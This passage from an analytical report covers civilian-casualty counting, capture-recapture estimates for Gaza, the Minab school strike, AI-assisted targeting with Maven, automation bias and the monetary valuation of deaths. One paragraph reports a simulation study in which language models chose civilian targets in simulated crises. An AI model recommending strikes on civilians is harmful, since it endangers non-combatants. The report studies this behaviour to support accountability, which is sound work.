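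The two kinds of count can differ greatly. In September 2021, The Intercept reported that the coalition had carried out 34,781 strikes in Iraq and Syria since 2014 and acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths. Airwars put the number between 8,317 and 13,190. That works out to one civilian death for every 25 strikes by the coalition's count and one for every three or four by Airwars'. Both totals are now five years old and should always appear with their date. The archive's overview page lists 3,001 incidents for the campaign but gives no newer death total.

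Some of the gap may come from errors in Airwars' count. In Mosul, where several forces were fighting at once, a family could easily have blamed an airstrike for a death caused by artillery, and assuming that victims were civilians could let some fighters into the count. But Airwars had identified 3,715 of the victims, more than two and a half times the coalition's entire total. Attribution errors would have to be extremely common to explain all of that difference.

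The coalition's count also had gaps that are hard to explain innocently. Britain hit 750 targets in Mosul, yet neither it nor France nor Belgium acknowledged any civilian deaths in the battle. Mark Lattimer, who campaigns for reparations for civilians, pointed out that Britain claimed its air force had killed about 3,000 fighters in Iraq. A force that can count dead fighters from the air should be able to find at least some dead civilians. Dutch journalists discovered that the Netherlands had carried out a 2015 strike that killed at least 70 civilians in Hawija, Iraq.

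Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, told The Intercept that most civilian deaths in war occur in small incidents that kill one or two people. Newspapers are least likely to report these incidents, and without press attention a military has little reason to re-examine them. The Pentagon's worldwide count for 2020 fits the same pattern, with 23 civilian deaths acknowledged compared with at least 102 recorded by Airwars.

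In Iran, The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. Admiral Cooper and his staff spent a weekend checking all 39 cases before his statement to Congress about Minab, and he said the other 38 did not involve US munitions. Israel was also bombing Iran, so he may be right, but a weekend is very little time to check 39 incidents, and checking for US munitions does not establish whether civilians died. Airwars records an 11-year-old boy killed in one of the 38, and every source that named an attacker blamed the US and Israel. An account should include that death, record CENTCOM's denial beside it, and mark the attacker as disputed.

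### Estimating the deaths nobody listed

In a long war, many deaths never appear on any list. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists invented to count animals, uses the overlap between existing lists to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them.

Suppose a hospital lists 100 dead and an online form for families lists 60, with 30 people on both. The hospital therefore caught half of the people on the families' list. If it also caught half of all the dead, the total is 200. The general formula is

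*total = first list × second list ÷ overlap*,

here 100 × 60 ÷ 30. The two lists contain 130 different people, so an estimated 70 appear on neither.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this calculation: nobody enters or leaves the population between lists, everyone has the same chance of appearing, appearing on one list doesn't affect appearing on the other, and there are no matching errors. Most of these assumptions fail in war. If the best-connected families report to both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If families fill in the form mainly because the hospital missed their relative, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Missed matches also make the estimate too high. If spelling differences hid 10 of the 30 matches in the example,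 the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the period from 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024. It used hospital records (22,347 people), an online survey by the Gaza health ministry (7,581) and social media obituaries (3,190), which together named 29,271 different people. It estimated 64,260 deaths from injury, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the method's assumptions. The ministry's official count was 37,877, so by this estimate it missed 41% of the deaths. News reports sometimes misstate this figure. The same gap is about 70% when calculated as a share of the official count.

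The published overlaps show why a third list helps. The two-list formula gives very different answers for each pair:

| Lists compared | People on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and survey | 2,126 | 79,700 |
| Hospital and obituaries | 1,370 | 52,000 |
| Survey and obituaries | 548 | 44,100 |

All three pairs describe the same dead, so the simple assumptions must be wrong somewhere. With three lists, researchers can allow each pair to overlap more or less than chance would produce. They still have to assume that the link between any two lists is equally strong among people on the third list and people absent from it. The number of unlisted deaths is then

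The number of deaths missing from all three lists can be estimated from the number recorded in each combination of lists: *(hospital only × survey only × obituaries only × all three) ÷ (hospital and survey only × hospital and obituaries only × survey and obituaries only)*.

With the Gaza numbers, this is (19,048 × 5,104 × 1,469 × 197) ÷ (1,929 × 1,173 × 351), or about 35,400. Adding the 29,271 listed people gives about 64,700, close to the published estimate even without that study's adjustments for age, sex and date. But more than half of the total is people who appear on none of the lists, and the assumption used to estimate their number can't be tested with the lists.

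Dulce Rubio and colleagues criticised the original study for averaging several models that make conflicting assumptions about the lists, since at most one of the models can be right. They also objected to how it filled in missing ages and dates before estimating. Two-thirds of the people who appeared only in obituaries were missing an age or a date. Their reanalysis gave 59,441 deaths, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. They describe this as about 26% above the official count of 37,877, but it is 57% above. The 26% figure is closer to the bottom of their interval, which is 34% above the official count.

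The agreement between these two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because both use the same three lists. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*. They surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza around the start of 2025, asked people to list household members who had been killed, and weighted the answers to represent the whole population. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths in the first 15 months, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The ministry's figure for that longer period was 34.7% lower. The two capture-recapture studies imply undercounts of 41% and 36%, so three estimates from two separate kinds of data roughly agree.

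Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, report that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry, which critics have accused of inflating deaths for political reasons. Household surveys probably undercount deaths as well, because a family with no survivors has nobody to answer the questions. Lists can also be incomplete. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, which also used capture-recapture, warns that its lists may not have reached small towns.

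These totals don't show who fired, or whether software proposed the target. In an account of AI-assisted strikes, they mainly help to check how much the incident records miss across a whole campaign. They add very little for a single building with a nearly complete list of names, like the school in Minab.

### Why the Minab tolls differ

The first tolls were low because rescuers were still digging. Within hours of the strike, Iranian state television reported 40 dead, and Minab's governor said 51. According to AP (2026), doctors at the local hospital had counted at least 108 bodies by the end of the day and thought that count was too low. The next day, an education official announced that 149 students had died. State media soon settled on 168 dead, and by 8 March the investigative group Bellingcat was citing reports of 175.

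On 9 April, the county prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156 after what he called detailed investigations. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman had said that about 40% of the bodies were unidentifiable at first, and many victims were identified only through DNA tests. The most likely explanation is that the early count included some victims more than once because the explosions had torn bodies apart. Early reports also seem to have described most of the dead as students. The prosecutor counted 120 students, well below the 149 announced on the second day.

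The higher number stayed in use after the correction. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, and its negotiating team called itself "Minab 168". AP also reports that Iran cut off the internet on the first day of the war, kept most foreign journalists out, and left families afraid to speak. These are good reasons to distrust an official Iranian toll, but the prosecutor's figure gains some credibility because it lowered the number of people Iran accused the US of killing.

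Airwars counts an officially named person toward its minimum only after it finds an independent source for the same person. Its minimum of 157 consists of 123 named children, none older than 13, and 34 named adults. Many of the sources are Iranian news outlets, some of them state-run, so their independence is limited. Still, the record includes interviews with parents, funeral photographs, and tributes from sports clubs, and it would be very hard to invent so many connected families.

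The prosecutor's and Airwars' counts are closer than their totals suggest. The prosecutor counted 35 adults, including a school bus driver. Airwars found reports of a driver's death but no name, so it included him only in the upper part of its range. The 34 other adults match by sex and role. The prosecutor also counted a six-month-old fetus. The remaining difference is three children, with 123 in Airwars' count and 120 in the prosecutor's. Some of the children may not have been pupils, the prosecutor may have missed some, or Airwars may have entered a child twice.

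A responsible entry gives the range, what each end rests on, and the date. For Minab it could read:

Airwars (updated 8 October 2026) counts 157 to 168 people killed, including 123 to 125 children, and 95 to 111 injured. A public list names everyone in the minimum death count. The upper figure allows for an unnamed driver and two children whom only one source names, and it matches an early state media toll. The prosecutor's total of 156 includes a fetus. The attacker was likely the United States, which has conceded none of the deaths.

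The date matters because Airwars revises its records. One older paragraph on the same page still gives a minimum of 152 deaths, including 117 children.

### What a death count leaves out

Airwars has named everyone in its minimum of 157 dead, but fewer than 20 of at least 95 injured. Injuries usually outnumber deaths, sometimes by a wide margin. *Occupation, displacement, and violence in the West Bank* draws on a UN database that recorded 68,220 Palestinian injuries and 1,092 deaths in the West Bank and Israel between 2014 and 2024, or about 62 injuries for each death. A single injury total can mix bruises with amputations, so the account should record how severe each injury is and how long it lasts.

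One girl hurt in the Minab strike spent about a month in hospital, and in late April she was still struggling with the physical and mental effects. Surgeons removed fragments from behind another girl's eye, and her father said the family had paid for her treatment without government help. A third girl, whose mother and brother died in the strike, had no serious physical injury but now sleeps badly and startles easily. These cases show that some survivors suffer lasting harm. To find out how many do, researchers would have to interview and examine all the survivors more than once, ideally asking the same questions each time.

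Damage to services can hurt people far from the strike. *Tracking civilian harm from the use of explosive weapons in populated areas* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, 2025) describes how the loss of schools, healthcare and livelihoods can affect a community for years. The Explosive Weapons Monitor's *Methodology* covers incidents that affect access to healthcare, education, aid, food and water. That is a good way to find damaged facilities, but damage to a village clinic and damage to a city hospital each count as one incident. To measure the loss, an investigator also needs to know how many people used the facility and how long it stayed closed.

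In a longer war, the indirect harm includes deaths from disease and from lost medical care. LSHTM, the London university that published the first capture-recapture study's results, stresses that the study's total leaves these deaths out. Spagat and colleagues used the Gaza household survey, which included them, to estimate 16,300 non-violent deaths, 8,540 more than pre-war trends would have predicted (the interval for this excess is 4,540 to 12,500). Only the excess should be counted as harm from the war, because the other deaths would probably have happened anyway.

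Existing medical records can sometimes replace a survey. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* used identity numbers to link the UN's health records of pregnant women in Gaza to the ministry's lists of deaths. This works only while clinics keep records. UN Women's *The cost of war in Gaza on women and girls* (2026) warns that the collapse of Gaza's health system disrupted death registration and the treatment of injuries, so the places with the most harm may have the worst data.

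Most of the omitted harms at Minab are measurable in principle:

| Harm | How to measure it | What the Minab record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting injury | Hospital records and repeated examinations | 95 to 111 injured; severity mostly unknown |
| Trauma | Repeated interviews with survivors and relatives | Individual accounts only |
| Lost schooling | Enrolment and attendance records | About 144 surviving pupils lost their school |
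| Lost income | Household surveys; victims' jobs and ages | Jobs known for most of the 34 named adults |
| Damaged services | Site inspections; numbers of users before and after | School destroyed; losses at the neighbouring clinic and pharmacy unknown |
| Displacement | Registration data and household surveys | Unknown |

Iran's education ministry said 264 pupils attended the school, and the prosecutor put the number of students killed at 120. That leaves roughly 144 pupils for an investigator to trace. School registers could show where they went next and whether they returned to school.

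## Estimating how much harm is due to missing deliberation

An investigator who has counted all the dead and injured still has to estimate how many of them more checking would have spared. Checking would not have spared all of them, because careful reviewers still miss some wrong targets, and attacks on valid targets kill bystanders whose deaths planners foresaw and accepted. To make the estimate, the investigator compares what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if people had had time to check. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so this is the least certain step in the account.

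The investigator also has to specify the one thing that changes. "More time to check" could mean that the same staff started a month earlier, that more people shared the work, or that commanders attacked fewer targets. Fewer attacks would also have spared some bystanders near valid targets, but better checking would not be the reason they survived.

### Software, speed and scale

Arguments about AI targeting often mix up three comparisons.

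| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without the software | The tool | Staff, time per target, number of strikes | The effect of the software |
| Fast and slow review | Time per target | Software, list of targets | Missing deliberation |
| Few and many strikes | Number of strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong | The effect of scale |

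Suppose a force without the software attacks 100 targets and gets 4% of them wrong, for 4 wrong strikes. With the software, it attacks 300 and gets 3% wrong, for 9 wrong strikes. A slower review of the same 300 would have cut the error rate to 1%, leaving 3. An advocate can correctly say that the software lowered the error rate, while a critic can correctly attribute 6 of the 9 mistakes either to the 200 extra strikes or to hurried review.

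The two counts of 6 add up to 12, more than the 9 mistakes that happened. They overlap because 4 of the mistakes were among the extra strikes and would also have been found in a slower review. Shares of blame from different comparisons therefore can't be added, and an account should name the comparison behind each figure. For missing deliberation, the comparison is between fast and slow review.

An attack in Syria in 2019 shows how the answers can differ. While US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, it killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack probably wouldn't have happened without the software, but a longer look might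 not have prevented it, since the raid was going on 300 metres away and the commander may have believed he couldn't wait. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so outsiders can't tell what the commander knew.

### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

Somalia offers something close to a before-and-after test. Maven arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase that US special forces used. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which The Intercept published with Airwars in November, compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the figures:

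| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll rose by 54. Part of that rise would have occurred even if each strike had been exactly as dangerous as before:

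*89 extra strikes × (25 ÷ 64) deaths per strike ≈ 35 deaths*

The remaining 19 deaths come from the higher death rate per strike. This split counts the extra strikes at the old rate. If we count them at the new rate, 46 deaths are due to the number of strikes and only 8 to the rate. Neither split is more correct, because about 11 of the deaths depend on both increases at once. Either way, most of the rise came from more strikes.

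The higher rate is based on few incidents. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) hurt civilians, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time. Deaths per harmful strike barely changed, at between two and three, so if the risk did rise, it was because strikes hurt civilians more often.

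This evidence is not enough to attribute any of the 54 deaths to AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules alone could explain both parts of the increase, because they permit strikes that commanders would otherwise have forgone, and those strikes are likely to be riskier for civilians.

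Moving approval down the chain also removed people who could have refused. Some of the 19 deaths may therefore be due to missing deliberation but not to AI. The data can't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths and that the looser rules caused more than 54.

To separate the effect of the looser rules from the effect of Maven, a researcher would need a comparable war with only one of the two changes. Iraq and Syria can't serve as the war without Maven, because Maven arrived there in the same month. A list of the strikes that Maven assisted would help more, but it is still secret.

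The rules changed again in 2025. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Trump lifted restrictions on strikes after returning to office, and that the US carried out a record 124 strikes in Somalia that year. If Africa Command was already using Maven by then, comparing 2024 with 2025 could show the effect of looser rules alone. But the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), so a repeat of the analysis would have to rely entirely on outside records of harm.

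### How readily people accept a wrong answer

In an experiment, unlike in Somalia, researchers decide who gets which advice and know the right answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

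Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Changing one's answer is an ambiguous sign of automation bias, though, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than tossing a coin.

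Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to settle the answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%.

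Those percentages understate the bias, because about half of the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the adviser had been extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. That is sensible if the description is true, but it makes officers easier to mislead if a supplier or a command exaggerates the testing.

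The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and treats this as evidence that they distrust algorithms. These figures are probably inflated. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. If it did, many of the "rejections" came from people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

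There are other reasons for caution. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and the civilians had answered in 2022, three years earlier. More importantly, neither experiment compared seconds of review with minutes, so they measure how people in a hurry treat advice but not how much people would benefit from more time.

Participants in these experiments could also check the advice against the aircraft on the screen, while the staff checking Minab may have had no such independent evidence. The experiments tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Bloomberg's sources described this second mistake when they said that some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

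An estimate of how much harm human review prevents has to subtract the errors that reviewers introduce. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 290 passengers died and that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot missile system, which killed three people. Faulty automated identification and an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed to both.

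*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) looked at cases involving Tesla's autopilot, airliners and air defence. It concluded that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that changes to training, design and procedures can reduce it. Giving users more time to deliberate may achieve little without those changes.

### How often the software is wrong

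The published accuracy figures for Maven are out of date. Its first models, fielded from 2017, identified objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites via The Intercept. The drone footage used to train those models came from Somalia, but nobody has shown that these rates applied there. In Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven's overall accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy still fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

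They would be hard to use even if they were current, because "accuracy" can combine two kinds of error. Software can miss a tank or label a tractor as a tank, and only the second error leads directly to an attack on the wrong thing. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Missing those targets is a military weakness, but it doesn't put a tractor driver in danger.

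False labels can also outnumber correct ones when real targets are rare. Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It correctly flags 90 of those, but also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. About 95% of all its labels are right, yet about 85% of the vehicles it flags are civilian. An investigator therefore needs to know the share of proposed targets that are wrong, which depends on how rare real targets are in the area searched as well as on how accurate the software is.

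Language models can also recommend attacking something they have correctly identified as civilian. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran three general-purpose models through 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Google's Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the simulation had no human reviewer, so these rates can't describe Maven. But the gap between the models shows that replacing one supplier's model with another's could change the error rate even if the rest of the system stays the same.

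Better software may not reduce wrong strikes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong proposals from 2% to 1%, but reviewers relax and catch only 50% of the wrong ones instead of 80%. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would then approve 5 wrong ones, up from 4.

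### When review pays

Delay can cost lives too, so the investigator needs a standard for how much checking was worth doing. Let *p* be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, *d* the share of those that review catches, *L* the loss from one wrong strike, *r* the cost of reviewing one target, and *w* the cost of waiting while someone reviews it. Review pays when

*d × p × L > r + w*

The left side is the expected loss that review averts per target. All losses and costs have to be in the same unit, whether money or lives.

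Suppose 1% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a 30-minute review of each target catches 80% of the wrong ones. The review takes 500 hours and prevents 8 of the 10 wrong strikes, or about 63 hours of work per wrong strike prevented. Forty-two people on 12-hour shifts could do it in a day. If an hour of their time costs $100, reviewing one target costs $50, and the review pays for itself if a wrong strike does more than $6,250 of damage. Almost any building is worth more than that, even with nobody inside, so saving staff time is a very poor reason to skip a review.

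These numbers assume that the alternative is no review at all. Real staff usually do some checking, so the harm due to missing deliberation is

*number of targets × p × L × (share slow review catches − share fast review catches)*.

If a hurried review would have caught 3 of the 10 errors anyway, missing deliberation accounts for 5 wrong strikes, not 8.

The harm from waiting depends heavily on the target. If a wrong strike kills ten civilians on average, review saves an average of 0.08 lives per target (0.8 × 0.01 × 10). Half an hour's delay does almost no harm if the target is a building, because it stays where it is. If the building has been on a list for years, reviewers can finish before the war begins and nobody has to wait. A mobile missile launcher may drive away. If it has a 20% chance of leaving within the half-hour, and a launcher that escapes kills two people on average, waiting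 leads to an average of 0.4 deaths, five times the number of lives review saves. With these assumptions, a 30-minute review of a launcher does more harm than good once the chance of escape passes 4%.

Delaying a strike on the building can sacrifice surprise, because people and equipment leave a base once bombing starts. That is a reason to review the building earlier. Speed is also easy to overrate. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks US leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in November. An investigator should ask what a command would have lost by striking a given building a day later, and should not accept the speed of the whole campaign as the answer.

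Reviewers also reject some valid targets, and the rule should include that cost. If *f* is the share of valid targets that review wrongly rejects and *V* is what the force loses each time, review pays when

*d × p × L > r + w + f × (1 − p) × V*.

In the example, averting 8 wrong strikes would also mean rejecting 2% of the 990 valid targets, or about 20. Leaving aside staff time and waiting, this is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does more than two and a half times as much harm as losing a valid target. The loss of a building is rarely final, since staff can look again and put it back on the list, but they may not get a second chance at a launcher.

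Spending half an hour on every entry would also waste much of that time. If 100 of the 1,000 entries carry warnings about old data, and those 100 contain 8 of the 10 errors, reviewing only those entries takes 50 hours and catches about 6 errors. That is about 8 hours of review for each wrong strike averted, compared with 63 for reviewing the whole list.

People probably overestimate *d* more often than any other quantity. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* points out that an infrared feed contains no information about colour. If colour is what distinguishes a civilian object from a military one, a reviewer won't find the mistake however long they study the feed. For men on the Lavender list by mistake, *d* was close to zero if officers mainly checked the target's sex.

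### Applying the rule to Minab

The school was a fixed building on a list that the US had been compiling for decades, so waiting had almost no downside before the war began, and the US chose when to begin it. At least one of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets was wrong, so the error rate was at least about 0.1%. Spending half an hour on every target would have taken 500 hours. Working 12-hour days, the civilian-harm team of ten that CENTCOM once had could have done this in about four days, while the one person who was left would have needed six weeks without a day off. The workload was also growing, as hundreds of new locations had reportedly been added to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays The Washington Post.

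*L* should be the average loss from a wrong strike, not Minab's death toll, because nobody knew in advance which target was wrong or how many people were inside. If that average was five deaths and review would have caught only half of the errors, then at an error rate of 0.1%, review saves one life for every 200 hours of work. When waiting does no harm, review is worthwhile unless a life is valued at less than 200 hours of work, which would be absurdly low. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed suggest that the real error rate was higher, which strengthens the case for review.

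Whether review would have caught this error depends on what the reviewers would have done. If they had only looked at the building the way staff already had, they would probably have missed the error. Comparing old and new photos, or searching the internet, would very likely have revealed the school, and experts told Albergotti that staff would then have taken the building off the list.

Catching the error might not have saved everyone. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school was fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation. Planners who knew about the children might still have bombed the base that morning, and the blast or a stray missile could have hurt some of the children. The planners might also have waited until the school was empty. An investigator should use the effects of the neighbouring strikes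 to estimate how many casualties would have happened anyway, and subtract them from the total.

If an independent check had an 80% chance of preventing the attack on the school, and a strike on the base alone would have killed no children, then about 126 of Airwars' minimum count of 157 deaths are attributable to the missing check. If the chance was 50%, the number is about 79. These are averages over possible outcomes, since a real check would have either prevented the attack or not. Both percentages are assumptions, but the painted walls, playground markings and public business listing make the higher one more plausible.

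The other two comparisons are less clear. The false label existed long before Maven, and a force without the software could easily have hit the same building. But it might have checked more carefully if nobody had relied on Maven to spot old data. The size of the campaign probably mattered less than its speed. According to The New York Times (2026), Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, so a naval base would probably have been near the top of a much shorter target list. The deaths in Minab are therefore much easier to attribute to poor checking than to AI or the number of strikes.

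### From an estimate to a measurement

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. A force that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. To estimate the error rate, it could start by re-examining a random sample of the targets it hit. If it draws 1,000 of the 13,000 from the Iran campaign and finds 10 that were wrong, the error rate among attacked targets is very likely between about 0.5% and 2%. If it draws 300 and finds none, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. The sample has to be random, because investigating only the strikes that made the news would greatly overstate the rate. Since reviewers had already removed some wrong targets before the attack, the force would need to add those back to get *p*.

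To measure *d*, a force could plant known errors in target lists during exercises, where a mistake harms nobody. It would randomly assign teams to work with or without the software, and to spend one minute or thirty on each target. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the software from the effect of time, and show whether extra time helps more when the software is in use. About 40 planted errors per group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 80%, though a few more would be wise because mistakes by the same team tend to be similar. The errors should include outdated database entries that match every file on the system, since a test with only obvious errors would make any review look effective.

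Estimates of the harm from waiting and from wrongly rejecting valid targets have to come from operational data. Commands would need to know how often a target moved during review, what it did next, and how many rejected targets later turned out to be valid. For past wars, the most useful release would be a strike-by-strike list showing whether software proposed the target, how long people reviewed it, and which rules applied. Researchers could then compare strikes on targets proposed by software with other strikes in the same country under the same rules. They would still have to account for the type of target, because staff may use the software for the hardest cases.

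## Valuing the harm and tracing what governments pay

When the US military pays for a civilian's death, it usually pays between $2,500 and $5,000. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $300,000 for each wage earner killed when its navy shot down an Iranian airliner. When US officials weigh the costs and benefits of a road-safety rule, they value each death prevented at $14.2 million. For the 157 dead in Minab, the road-safety figure gives a total nearly 3,000 times as large as military payments of $5,000 each. An investigator therefore needs to know what each figure is for before choosing one.

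### Four ways to put money on a death

An ex gratia scale shows what a military is willing to give. The Intercept's *Civilian Victim of U.S. Drone Strike Starts GoFundMe to Save His Legs* reports that the going rate in the Vietnam War was $33 for an adult and half that for a child. In Afghanistan, payments for one life ranged from $124 to $15,000. The losses themselves surely did not vary 120-fold, so these payments are a poor measure of harm, though they are a fair guide to what a family might receive.

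A negotiated settlement is the sum that two sides accept to end a dispute. It depends on how strong the claim is and how long each side can wait, so a government with a case before an international court can hold out for much more than a widow can.

A court award tries to replace what the survivors have lost. For a death, the main part is usually the support that the dead person would have given the family:

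*yearly income × share spent on the family × years of work left*

The court then reduces the total, because money received today can earn interest. Suppose a farm worker earned $3,000 a year, spent two-thirds of it on his family and had 30 years of work ahead of him. His family has lost $60,000, which is worth about $39,000 today at 3% interest. The same calculation for someone who earned $60,000 a year gives $784,000. Many courts add an amount for grief, without which the death of a retired grandmother would be valued at close to nothing.

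Regulators decide how much to spend on preventing deaths using the value of a statistical life, which represents what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk, and each would pay $142 to remove it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes grew. Nobody receives this money. The figure suits decisions made before anyone knows who will die, such as how long to check a target list.

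The methods differ most in how they value children. The Vietnam scale paid half as much for a child as for an adult, and the airliner settlement paid half as much for anyone who didn't earn a wage. In contrast, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told its economists in 2024 to test their results with a value of $26 million for under-18s, twice the adult value. It withdrew that guidance on 24 February 2026, four days before the Minab strike. In its withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2026), the commission objected that the doubling relied on only four surveys of what people said they would pay, and that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. For a school with 123 children among its dead, doubling the value of a child would add about $1.7 billion.

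### Objections to a price

Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life, and no sum would make good the death of a child. The value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, not on what they would accept for a daughter's death. A figure is needed mainly because people who draw up budgets add up the items that have numbers, so a loss without a number tends to count as zero. If a force leaves the loss from a wrong strike out of the rule for when review is worthwhile, it will conclude that no review is ever worth an hour of staff time.

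The cut to CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, from ten people to one, shows how this can happen. If each post cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the cut saved $1.8 million a year. A budget office that put no dollar value on civilian deaths would count only the saving. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the nine posts would have covered their cost by preventing about one death every eight years.

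A more serious objection is that most methods value harm to poorer victims less. Methods based on lost income do this directly. The value of a statistical life also rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety, and analysts often adjust it for income when they apply it to another country. If the average income in Minab were a tenth of the American average and the value fell in proportion, each death would count as $1.42 million, and a mistake there would appear to cost less than the same mistake in the United States.

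An investigator should use the American figure for the main estimate and publish the figure scaled by income beside it. There is a decent argument for scaling when a country decides its own safety spending, because a poor country that spent as much as the US on crash barriers would have less left for clinics, which its people might well prefer. But the people of Minab don't pay for American target review and gain nothing when the US saves money on it. The US pays for that review, and its agencies generally apply one value to everyone a domestic rule protects, whatever they earn.

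### Iran Air Flight 655

The closest precedent for Minab is from 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Airbus airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system in the world, which tracks aircraft automatically and displays them to the crew. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, describes how the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter.

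The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's equipment picked up a military identification signal, probably from an F-14 on the ground, and an operator attributed it to the airliner. An officer had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the plane was 27 minutes late and the two airports were in different time zones.

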